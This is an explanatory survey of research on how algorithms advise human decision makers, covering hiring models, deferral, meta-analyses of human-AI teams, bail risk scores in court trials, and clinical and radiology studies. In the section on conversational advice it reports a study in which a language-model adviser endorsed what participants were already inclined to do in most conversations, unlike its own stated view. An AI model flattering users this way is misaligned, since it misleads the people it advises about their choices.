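# How algorithms should advise human decision makers: prediction, recommendation and deferral

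## What is the problem of advising a human decision maker?

Algorithmic decision support is the use of computer programs to inform decisions that people make. A program uses data about a case to compute a score, an alert or a suggested action. A person, who often knows other things about the case, then decides. Judges in the United States read risk scores before deciding whether a defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. Hospital software alerts doctors when a patient is likely to become critical. Hiring managers read ratings of applicants. Research on the subject comes from statistics, economics, psychology and computer science. Its central design question is how to build a program whose output has an effect only through a person's decision.

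Psychologists who study advice between people define it broadly. *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions* (Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues, 2023) defines it as any opinion or information that an adviser shares with a decision maker about a specific decision. The same definition covers anything a machine provides to a person before the person decides, whether a suggested action, a score, a set of options or a few selected facts.

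### The hiring case

A manager has to decide whether to hire an applicant. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) uses this case to introduce notation that fits most of the field. The machine receives features X, such as test results and employment history. The manager has private information U, such as what they learned from talking to the applicant. The machine sends a recommendation R, which is "hire", "don't hire" or nothing. The manager then makes a decision D, and an outcome Y follows. X and U may overlap, since the manager may have read the résumé the machine processed, but neither has to contain the other.

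Suppose that hiring costs c, a number between 0 and 1, that a good worker brings in 1 and a bad one 0, and that rejecting the applicant yields 0. Someone who knew both X and U would hire whenever the probability that the applicant is good, given both, is at least c, but nobody knows both. The machine has only X, so the best rule it could follow alone is to recommend hiring whenever the probability that the applicant is good, given X, is at least c. This is the *automation benchmark*, the rule that would be best if the firm carried out the machine's output directly. Ordinary machine learning aims for this rule by training a model to predict who turns out well and then setting a cut-off.

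Two more terms describe the manager. The *active decision* is the one the manager takes when the machine gives no recommendation. *Compliance* means that the manager takes the recommended action when there is one. McLaughlin and Spiess show that these two terms are enough if a recommendation can only move the decision towards the recommended action. D then equals R if the machine makes a recommendation and the manager complies, and otherwise equals the active decision. The assumption excludes a contrarian who hires an applicant because the machine advised against it, which seems reasonable for any sensible algorithm. Both terms still depend on the machine's whole *policy*, the complete rule for what an agent does in response to each thing it may observe. For example, a "hire" recommendation means little if every applicant gets one. Data on how managers respond to one algorithm may therefore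 be a poor guide to how they would respond to another.

*Complementarity* means that a human and a machine together do better than either does alone. Human-machine teams in many experiments fail to meet this demanding standard. For example, a manager who improves with a machine's advice may still do worse than the machine alone.

*Deferral* means that the machine leaves a case to the human, which is written as an empty R. *Delegation* means that the human leaves a case to the machine and does not review its choice. *Teaming Up with AI* (Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) describes programmers who hand a task to a fleet of coding agents and don't intend to check the result line by line. Similarly, a manager delegates if she lets software reject the weakest half of the applicants and does not read their files. If she reads each file and then follows the software's recommendation, she is complying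 with it rather than delegating.

### Why the most accurate predictor need not be the best adviser

When a manager makes the final decision, an algorithm's recommendation has value only if it changes that decision. Advising the manager to hire someone they would have hired anyway adds nothing, even if the advice is correct.

McLaughlin and Spiess built an online experiment around this point. Each of 1,083 subjects made 25 hypothetical hiring decisions. The subject knew which role the applicant wanted (engineering, sales or communications), while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. A rational agent with either piece of information alone would have decided correctly 76% of the time.

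One group of subjects received the automation benchmark, which recommended hiring type E because at least half of all type E applicants were good. Another group received an algorithm whose designers had left engineers out of the calculation because they assumed subjects would hire engineers whatever it recommended. Most of the remaining type E applicants were bad, so this algorithm recommended against hiring type E. The two algorithms agreed on every other type. Subjects with the benchmark's advice got 76.2% of decisions right, against 69.5% for subjects with no advice. Subjects with the other algorithm got 81.6% right, even though it could not have beaten the benchmark if its recommendations had been carried out directly. The setting was favorable because the designers knew exactly how role, type and quality were related, and subjects had a chart showing this. Real firms seldom have such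 information.

Besides private information, another reason a good predictor may be a poor adviser is that the person may ignore some of its answers. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, consider a person who either accepts the machine's answer or solves the case alone. A correct decision scores 1, a mistake subtracts β, and solving the case subtracts λ for effort. The person solves cases correctly with probability a. To maximize the expected score, the person should accept the machine's answer when its confidence is at least a − λ/(1 + β). For a person who never errs, with λ at 0.5 and β at 1, the threshold is 0.75. The person ignores answers below the threshold, so improving their accuracy doesn't help. A designer would do better to give up some accuracy there in exchange for more correct answers above the threshold.

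The case against training a model for accuracy is stronger than the case for training it for the team's benefit instead. The experiments by Bansal and colleagues support this alternative less firmly than the algebra does. On a dataset of hospital deaths, a linear model trained for the team's benefit lost 0.4 percentage points of accuracy but raised the team's expected payoff, calculated from the model's own stated probabilities, from 0.694 to 0.760. When the researchers scored the decisions simply as right or wrong, the payoff fell from 0.8 to 0.765.

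### Three pictures of the human

A designer who accepts all this needs to make assumptions about the person being advised, and the main approaches differ in those assumptions.

One approach is to predict how the human will respond to advice. The designer fits a *response model*, which describes how the decision depends on the advice and may be assumed or learned from data. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) models each judge as having a default decision, which the judge would make without a score, and a degree of responsiveness to the score. Responsiveness may vary with the share of the judge's cases that come with a score, limits on the judge's capacity, and low trust. In the hiring case, the firm would estimate how likely the manager is to hire a given applicant with and without a recommendation, and send recommendations where they help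 most. A weakness of this approach is that the manager's habits may change when the advice changes.

Other researchers treat the human as a reader who draws conclusions from a message, and they design the message for how that person reads. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies algorithms that pick out facts about a case for a person to consider. The rule that determines what the machine reveals in each case is its *disclosure policy*. If the machine highlights a two-year gap in an applicant's employment, one manager may simply note the gap, while another asks why the machine picked that fact and infers that the rest of the file was unremarkable. The best algorithm for people who reason like the second manager is more complex, and it may confuse people who don't. Readers can also overlook information they already have. In a test from *ComplLLM* (2026),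 a large language model that already had a research paper and its reviews made better decisions after it received signals drawn from those same reviews.

In the deferral approach, the human is a second expert to whom the machine sends cases. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020) takes this approach, in which a learned rule decides which cases go to the expert, and contrasts it with the more familiar arrangement where the expert accepts or rejects the machine's answer. Strict deferral involves hardly any advice. The machine decides the cases it keeps and the manager decides the others, notified only that a case has arrived. The designer needs to know how often the manager errs, and on which kinds of applicant.

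### Coordination and cooperation

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen distinguish two things that any joint work requires, coordination and cooperation, and illustrate them with road traffic. Drivers must coordinate on which side of the road to use, and they have no conflict over the choice because either side works if everyone picks it. Keeping to that side takes cooperation, because a driver in a hurry can gain by crossing over to overtake.

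In advice, *coordination* is the fit between the machine's rule for giving advice and the human's rule for using it, when both serve the same goal. Suppose the machine sends a manager no recommendation for some applicants. The designer may have intended the blank to mean "the data don't settle this, use your own judgment" or "nothing here worth recommending", and the manager may read it either way. Either convention can work well if the designer and manager share it. If they don't, the manager rejects applicants who deserved a closer look, or spends hours on applicants whom the machine had in effect ruled out. Testing the two rules separately wouldn't reveal the fault, because neither rule is wrong on its own.

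In *A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) describe a "coordination problem" in which a machine and a human must each find the policy that works best with the other's, despite having only limited knowledge of the other's information and possible policies. They assume that both pursue the same reward.

*Cooperation* is acting for the common goal when one's own interests differ from it. McLaughlin and Spiess allow for a manager who prefers to hire people they get along with, even when those people are less likely to be good at the job. Such a manager may understand every recommendation and still override it. A bonus tied to how well recruits perform might change this manager's hiring, but explaining what a blank means will not. If a manager has instead misread the blank, the explanation is needed and the bonus does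 little.

### Where the research came from

The oldest strand of research compares people's predictions with those of formulas. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. For each man he counted how many of 21 factors, such as age and previous offences, were favourable or unfavourable to success on parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that three prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than this tally and failure much worse, and left many cases undecided. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors with an equation that used only an aptitude score and high-school grades. The counsellors had the same information, plus further test results and an interview with each student. They predicted as well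 as the equation for women and worse for men.

By 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, about 20 studies had compared human predictions with those of a statistical formula. Grove and Meehl later counted 136. The formula was clearly better in 64, the two were about equal in another 64, and the human was clearly better in 8. In most of these studies the humans had all the information the formula had and more, so people with private information do not always use it well.

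Recht (2025) argues in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that part of the result is close to arithmetic. If everyone with the same recorded data must get the same prediction, and predictions are judged by their average score, the best prediction for each group depends only on how often the outcome occurred in that group. Under a squared-error score, it is exactly that frequency. A statistical rule is therefore hard to beat under these conditions if the future resembles the past. The automation benchmark relies on this reasoning, which assumes that the human has the same data as the formula. In Meehl's example of a human who knows more, a professor goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has a broken leg this Friday. An observer who knows about the leg should overrule the statistical prediction. Meehl accepted this, and added that someone should keep count of how often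 such overrulings turn out to be right.

Grove and Meehl criticised clinicians who said that they used both statistical formulas and their own judgement. If the equation favours a dental-school applicant and the committee doesn't, the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. This is true of any single case, but it leaves open whether a rule could determine, across many cases, when the committee should prevail. Later work on advice and deferral looks for such rules.

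Psychologists have separately studied how people use the advice they receive. Their standard experiment is the judge–advisor system, introduced by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995, in which the "judge" is whoever makes the decision. In the usual version, a participant makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and may then revise. The weight of advice is (final − initial) / (advice − initial), so a participant who starts at 50, is advised 100 and ends at 65 gives the advice a weight of 0.3. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found average weights of 0.32, 0.37 and 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested low, neutral and high quality, respectively.

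Averaging two independent, well-meant estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5, usually improves accuracy, so people generally give advice too little weight. A weight below 0.5 is reasonable for someone who knows more than the adviser. But *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, an experiment with 46 participants, compared people with a calculated optimum and found that they gave too little weight even to advisers more competent than themselves.

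Researchers have since run the same procedure with AI systems as advisers, as *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* recounts. The tradition has produced less on how to advise. Of the 143 studies that Kämmer and colleagues reviewed, 93% took the decision maker's perspective and 14.7% the adviser's (some took both). *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) takes the way people weigh advice as given and examines what an adviser who anticipates it should recommend. If a person gives advice a weight of 0.37, an adviser who wants to move their estimate from 50 to 60 has to overshoot and name 77.

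The idea of deferral comes from engineering. In 1957 C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, when it may refuse a fixed share of them. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys later work and describes such a system as a predictor combined with a rejector that decides when to withhold the prediction. It distinguishes rejection for ambiguity from rejection for novelty. In hiring, ambiguity would arise when applicants with nearly identical files have different outcomes, and novelty when an applicant comes from a trade that is absent from the training data. More training data may resolve novelty, but it can't resolve ambiguity when the facts that determine the outcome are missing from X.

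For decades, researchers in this literature ignored who received the rejected cases, as *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) points out. A classifier that is unsure about an applicant will pass the file to the manager even if the manager is worse at judging that sort of applicant. In 2018, Madras and colleagues trained the classifier to take the human's accuracy into account, and called the method learning to defer.

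## Does machine advice improve human decisions?

On average, people make better decisions with a machine's advice than without it, but worse decisions than whichever of the two performs better alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reports both results in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people did alone, how well the machine did alone, and how well people did with the machine's help.

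The experiments measured performance in different ways, such as accuracy, error or rated quality, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted 370 results to a common scale, Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with machine help outperformed people working alone by 0.64. They did worse than the better of the human or machine alone by 0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 0.39.

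In an experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, machine advice improved people's decisions, but the machine was more accurate by itself. People working alone classified 55% of the reviews correctly, and the machine classified 73% correctly. Seeing the machine's predictions raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, to 69%. A company that must keep a person in charge should therefore want this advice, but it should use the machine alone if it cares only about accuracy and is free to choose.

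The same researchers ran the same design with photographs of birds. The machine again scored 73%, but people alone scored 81%, and people with the machine's predictions reached 90%. This is complementarity, and Vaccaro and colleagues found a similar split across their collection. On average, the combination beat both by 0.46 where people were better than the machine, but fell short of the machine by 0.54 where the machine was better. They suggest that people who are good at a task can also tell when to trust the advice. Stubbornness may contribute, since people who stay close to their own judgment lose little when that judgment is the better one, but it can't explain why some combinations beat both the person and the machine.

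The researchers pick the better of human and machine after seeing the results, whereas a firm has to choose in advance. When the two are about equally good, chance also inflates the higher score. This may explain some small shortfalls, but it is unlikely to explain the one in the hotel-review experiment, where the machine scored 18 points higher than the humans.

The type of task also mattered. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, and there the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.27. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, it did better by 0.19. Only 34 results came from creation tasks and the gain there could be zero, but the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that in creation tasks the machine can do the routine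 parts, whereas in most decision experiments the human and the machine each make the whole decision and the human then makes the final choice. Only three experiments assigned the human and the machine separate parts of a task in advance. Showing people the machine's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

Most of these machines were not generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative systems, using AI agents to find the papers, read them and extract the results. By 26 October 2026 the collection held 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier analysis. People with AI assistance outperformed unassisted people by 0.53 but fell short of the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 results, because most experimenters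 never measured the AI alone.

People and AI did better together when they divided the work. Explanations, which had made no difference in the earlier analysis, were this time associated with larger gains over people alone. Vaccaro and colleagues treat both findings as ideas to test in further experiments, since studies in which people and AI divide the work may differ from the rest in other ways. They checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage of the automated process. They also included only peer-reviewed papers, so the AI systems in the collection are older than those in use now.

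### Relying too little and too much

A person who receives advice can err by rejecting correct advice (under-reliance) or accepting wrong advice (over-reliance). In a yes-or-no task, the assisted person's accuracy equals the machine's accuracy, minus the share of cases in which the person overrules a correct answer, plus the share in which the person overrules a wrong one. People are therefore less accurate than the machine when they overrule more correct answers than wrong ones.

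People can resist bad advice well and still reject much of the good advice they get. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people could compare their own answer with a machine's. When the two disagreed, people kept their own answer 80% of the time if the machine was wrong, but adopted the machine's answer only 34% of the time if it was right. The machine was right in most of the disagreements.

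*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) offers a well-known explanation for under-reliance. In one experiment, 361 participants played an admissions officer and predicted how business students had ranked among their classmates. In a practice round of 15 students, some participants saw a statistical model's predictions and the true results, some made their own predictions and saw the results, and some did both. A control group skipped the round. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus.

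The model's predictions were off by an average of 22 percentile points, compared with 27 for the participants' own. Yet people who had watched the model make predictions were less likely to bet on it than those who had not. Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of predictions saw the model do better, but they were still among the least likely to choose it. Seeing the model make mistakes lowered people's confidence in it, while seeing the larger human mistakes did not consistently lower their confidence in the human. The pattern also appeared when people predicted how states ranked in airline traffic, where human errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Dietvorst and colleagues called this *algorithm aversion*. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), a follow-up by the same researchers, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm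 if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly.

*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reported an apparently opposite result, that people rely more on advice when they are told it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, then saw the advice "163 pounds" and could revise their guess. Half were told the advice came from an algorithm and half that it came from other people. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm averaged other people's guesses. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when it was attributed to an algorithm, and 30% when it was attributed to people. The researchers found the same preference in forecasts of song rankings and in predictions of who would find whom attractive. They also asked 119 academics to predict the result of the attraction experiment,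 and on average the academics expected people to prefer human advice.

The two findings are compatible because Logg and colleagues compared an algorithm with a human adviser before participants had seen either make a mistake, whereas Dietvorst and colleagues measured what happens after people see the algorithm err. Dietvorst and colleagues' control groups, who had not seen it err, chose the model at least as often as the human. When Logg and colleagues reused the airline task without a practice round, 88% of participants preferred the algorithm to another participant, and 66% preferred it to themselves. People can thus start out trusting an algorithm more than a stranger, and often more than themselves, but lose confidence in it quickly when it errs.

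People who show algorithm appreciation can still rely too little on the algorithm. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told participants that the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 people. Such an average is so much better than one person's guess that the best weight to give it is close to 1, but participants gave it 0.34. They gave a single stranger's advice 0.24, where the best weight is about 0.5. The algorithm's advice thus received more weight than the stranger's but fell further short of the best weight. In another experiment, 70 national security professionals largely ignored advice from any source and forecast less accurately than lay people who had received the algorithm's advice.

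These experiments used one-off numerical advice, but people now mostly get machine advice in conversation. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, November 2026) reports an experiment in which participants decided how to split a possible lottery prize of £97 between themselves and a malaria charity. They first discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, another participant or nobody. The researchers told them truthfully which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those who talked to a person believed that it was one. Participants rated the AI advisers as far more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human ones, and this also held among those who believed they had talked to a person. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of the differences was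 statistically significant.

One reason may be that the AI and human advisers recommended much the same thing. When they named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. When asked outside a conversation how to split the money, the same model gave all £97 to charity in all 20 trials. In conversation it deferred to the user. The researchers coded 87% of the AI advisers as endorsing what the participant was inclined to do, compared with 47% of the human advisers. The experiment shows that people's ratings of an adviser are a poor measure of its influence on them. It can't show whether anyone decided better, because there is no correct amount to donate.

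### Judges with risk scores

Advice is harder to evaluate in court than in a laboratory, where the experimenter knows the right answer to every question. If a judge releases a defendant, the records later show whether the police arrested that person again. But if the judge sets bail and the defendant stays in jail, nobody learns what would have happened after release. Statisticians call this the *selective labels problem*. It also arises in hiring, where a firm never finds out how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

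In a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the court received a computer-generated risk assessment, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), for half of first hearings between mid-2017 and the end of 2019. The PSA uses age and criminal history to score a defendant's risk of missing court dates, of new crime and of new violent crime, and it comes with a recommendation on bail. The judicial officer then decided whether to require cash or release the defendant on a signature alone. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an early analysis of preliminary data, found that the PSA had little overall effect on decisions.

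*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports that the full data showed a modest effect on decisions and no significant effect on outcomes. Defendants with the second-highest score for new crime got a signature release in 45% of cases when the court saw the assessment, against 58% when it didn't. The share of defendants who faced new criminal charges or arrests was 28% with the assessment and 27% without, a difference that chance could easily produce. Missed court dates, days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly either.

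Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. One is that the scores did a poor job of separating high-risk from low-risk defendants in this county. The other is that bail itself may have had little effect, since they estimate that only about 5% of defendants would have behaved differently depending on whether they had to pay. If so, changing the bail decision would rarely have changed the outcome, even with perfect predictions.

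It is harder to determine whether the judge's decisions became more accurate, because the data don't show which defendants received bail needlessly. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, found a way to measure the change. A defendant counts as harmless here if release without bail would not have led to a new arrest. Cases were randomly assigned to come with or without a score, so the share of harmless defendants is the same in both halves of the trial, apart from sampling error. Every harmless defendant either goes free, which the data show, or receives needless bail. If 60% of all cases end in release without a new arrest when the judge has no score, and 62% when the judge has one, needless bail must be two percentage points less common with the score, although nobody knows how common it is in either half.

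In interim data on 1,891 first arrests, the judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it. Neither needless bail nor releases followed by a new arrest changed significantly. The method assumes that the score affects a defendant only through the judge's decision and that seeing a score in one case doesn't influence the judge's decision in the next. A judge who has seen hundreds of scores might learn how the software rates defendants and apply that to cases without a score, which would make the trial understate the effect.

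A rule that followed the PSA automatically is harder to assess, because it would have released some people whom the judge did not, and nobody observed how they would have behaved. Ben-Michael and colleagues could calculate only upper and lower limits for this comparison, but these were enough to show that the PSA alone would have imposed more needless bail than the judge did. So would Llama 3, an open language model that received the same inputs as the PSA. Llama 3 is now far behind the best models, so its result is weak evidence of what a current system could do, especially with the whole case file.

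A second trial, in four Utah counties, allows stronger conclusions but requires a stronger assumption. Judges there made the first decision from documents alone, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained those documents. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, can therefore assume that judges' decisions in cases with the same documents differ only by chance. This lets them estimate how the PSA would have performed alone, rather than only set limits on how well it could have performed. Across 9,855 cases, judges were much harsher than the PSA and moved towards it when they saw it. Cases in which the PSA recommended release and the judge demanded cash made up 52.7% without the assessment and 46.1% with it.

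Imai and colleagues also object that a risk score estimates only how likely a defendant is to offend if released. It doesn't separate people whom bail would deter from people who would offend either way, or from people whom bail would make more likely to offend. They propose a "triage score" that accounts for what would happen under each possible decision. The distinction matters most in a place like Dane County, if the 5% estimate is right, because a judge there can infer almost nothing from a high risk score about whether bail would help.

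The trials show what happens when judges receive a score, but not which judges use it well. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied individual judges in a court that already used an algorithm. The judges also saw information that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charge and signs of mental illness. NBER's summary of the study, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, reports that the judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of recommendations to detain. In these overrides, 90% of the judges were less accurate than the algorithm, and most did no better than if they had chosen at random which recommendations to override. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

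This study relied on existing differences between judges rather than a randomised trial. Cases reach judges more or less at random, and some judges release far more people than others, so the lenient judges' cases show how the kinds of defendants whom strict judges detain behave after release. The method can compare a judge with the algorithm, which the Dane County trial could do only within limits, but it has to extrapolate for defendants whom almost every judge detains.

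In Dane County the judge did better than the software, whereas here most judges did worse. The two results come from different courts and different algorithms. The Dane County comparison also judged the PSA by its own recommendations, which are fairly harsh and lead to needless bail even if the scores rank defendants sensibly. Judges also differ in skill. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of the research on courts, cites an estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. If a court gave every judge the same freedom to override the algorithm, some judges' overrides would reduce accuracy and others' would improve it.

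Judges may also follow advice for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases and not in others. In borderline cases, a recommendation of leniency made a lenient decision 30–40% more likely. Albright interprets this as judges responding to the protection from blame that the recommendation gives them if the defendant reoffends. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges up for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, while pretrial misconduct hardly changed. In both studies, a response model fitted to the judges' behaviour would mix up the effect of the information in the advice with the effect of being protected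 from blame.

### Child-welfare screeners and clinicians

The judges' overrides were mostly bad, but people can sometimes recognise a machine's mistakes. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-welfare hotline see a risk score for each family before deciding whether to investigate. A software fault made some of the scores wrong for a time. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, calculated the correct scores and compared cases where staff had seen a correct score with cases where they had seen a wrong one. Staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

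The staff didn't know which scores the fault had affected, so it created a natural experiment that tests whether people notice a malfunction. The experiment can't show whether people improve on a tool that works as intended, because a score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have displayed, regardless of what later happened to the child.

Medical images are easier to study because a panel of experts can establish an answer for every case, whatever the doctor decided. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) had professional radiologists assess chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, and with and without the patient's clinical history. The history improved their assessments, but the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the AI was more accurate than most of the radiologists. Assessments improved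 when the AI's predictions were confident and got worse when they were uncertain.

Two errors explain much of this result. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading. They also treated it as independent evidence, although they and the AI had looked at the same image and would tend to make some of the same mistakes. Treating the two readings as independent counts the same evidence twice and makes a person too confident when the AI agrees. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these errors, it would usually be better to give a case either to the radiologist or to the AI than to a radiologist with AI advice.

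Early results with language models looked similar. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to GPT-4 and 74% for those with only their usual reference sources, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. But written cases suit a language model, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen what to write down.

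Newer studies in real clinics are more encouraging. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a language model that checked their notes in the background and alerted them only when it detected a likely error, rather than giving a prediction in every case. Physicians who later reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among these clinicians. The study had no group in which the model decided alone, so it measures how much the model helped clinicians, but not whether clinicians with the model did better than the model would have done alone.

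The largest trial of AI-read scans tested AI advice together with a change in how many radiologists read each scan. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) compared standard screening in Sweden, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, with screening in which AI sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two. The AI also marked suspicious areas. Among about 106,000 women, the second method found 29% more cancers and required 44% fewer readings. A 2026 follow-up by Gommers and colleagues counted cancers found between screenings, which indicate what the radiologists had missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, enough to show that the new method was no worse. The trial measured the combined effect, so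 it can't show how much came from the marks on the image, which are advice, and how much from the rule that set the number of radiologists.

### Is complementarity the right yardstick?

Much of this evidence counts as disappointing only because researchers compare the assisted human with whichever does better alone, the human or the machine. In *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) point out that this test is usually pass or fail, and ignores how large the team's advantage is and what resources it took to achieve.

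A team that errs in 9.9% of cases passes the test if the machine alone errs in 10% and the doctor alone errs more often, even if every case now takes the doctor an extra half hour. A team that errs in 44% of cases also passes if its members err in 45% and 50%, though nobody should rely on it. A team that passes on average may still do worse than either member for some group of patients or defendants. Besides accuracy, a court or hospital has to consider fairness, accountability and staff workload. The test also requires the correct answers, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the advice about a current patient.

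Ferrario and colleagues still want to keep the concept of complementarity, but in a more modest role. They argue that a record of complementarity on past cases is evidence that a human and a machine form a reliable process for a particular task. Patients, managers and regulators can weigh it with other evidence, such as whether the result holds after a software update and whether the people involved are competent. They also ask researchers to report the size of the gain alongside the time, training and monitoring needed to obtain it, and to aim for what they call efficient complementarity.

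Vaccaro and colleagues rightly concede most of the objection by accepting that the comparison with unassisted people is the relevant one where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation. Even then, measuring the machine alone shows how much accuracy the human's involvement adds or removes. The great majority of studies of generative AI still omit this measurement. In the hotel-review experiment, human involvement lowered accuracy by four percentage points. A court might gladly accept that loss to have a decision maker who can hear an appeal to mercy and answer for the result, while a website that filters reviews probably would not.

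## Can a machine predict what a human will decide, and what is the prediction good for?

A machine that advises a person can try to predict three things. In the hiring case, these are the outcome (whether an applicant would be good at the job), the manager's active decision (what the manager would do without a recommendation), and the manager's response to advice (what the manager would do after each recommendation the machine might send).

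These three predictions need different data. A firm learns outcomes only for the people it hires, but it has a record of the manager's unaided decision for every past applicant, so unaided decisions are the easiest to learn to predict. Responses to advice are the hardest, because the manager sees at most one recommendation for each applicant, and nobody observes what the manager would have done after a different one.

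### Predicting defendants and predicting judges

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) predicted both outcomes and unaided decisions. They used records of New York City bail decisions from 2008 to 2013 and gave their algorithm each defendant's age, criminal record and current case.

The records had the selective labels problem. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that the data for judging a new system come from the decisions the system is supposed to improve. Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of the problem by using differences between judges, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang later did.

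Suppose that lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80, and that both groups see similar defendants. The researchers take the 90 whom the lenient judges released and remove the 10 that the algorithm rates riskiest. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 whom the strict judges released. All of these defendants went free, so there are records of how they behaved. The comparison shows whether the algorithm or the strict judges made the better choice of 10 more defendants to jail. It can't show how the algorithm would have done with the 10 defendants whom the lenient judges kept in jail.

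The study's best-known estimates, quoted in Chilton's *Judges as Referees*, are that following the algorithm could have reduced crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. "Crime" here means failing to appear in court, the risk that judges were supposed to consider under New York law. Because the estimates cover all defendants, they require the further assumption that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. They are also estimates for an algorithm that decides in the judge's place, and advising judges may have less effect. In the Dane County trial, showing judges a score made no significant difference to outcomes.

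Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model to predict from the same recorded facts whether a judge would release a defendant. They simulated a court that released the defendants whom judges would usually release, and it did better than the real judges.

A judge departs from the model of the judges when influenced by something outside the records, such as a lawyer's argument, the defendant's manner or the judge's own mood. If these influences were useful on balance, the judges should have beaten the model. They did worse, so the departures look mostly like noise. This inference assumes that the judges were trying to prevent missed court dates, and a judge who jailed someone to protect a victim would look noisy by this measure. It also concerns judges as a group, and some of them may use what they see in court well.

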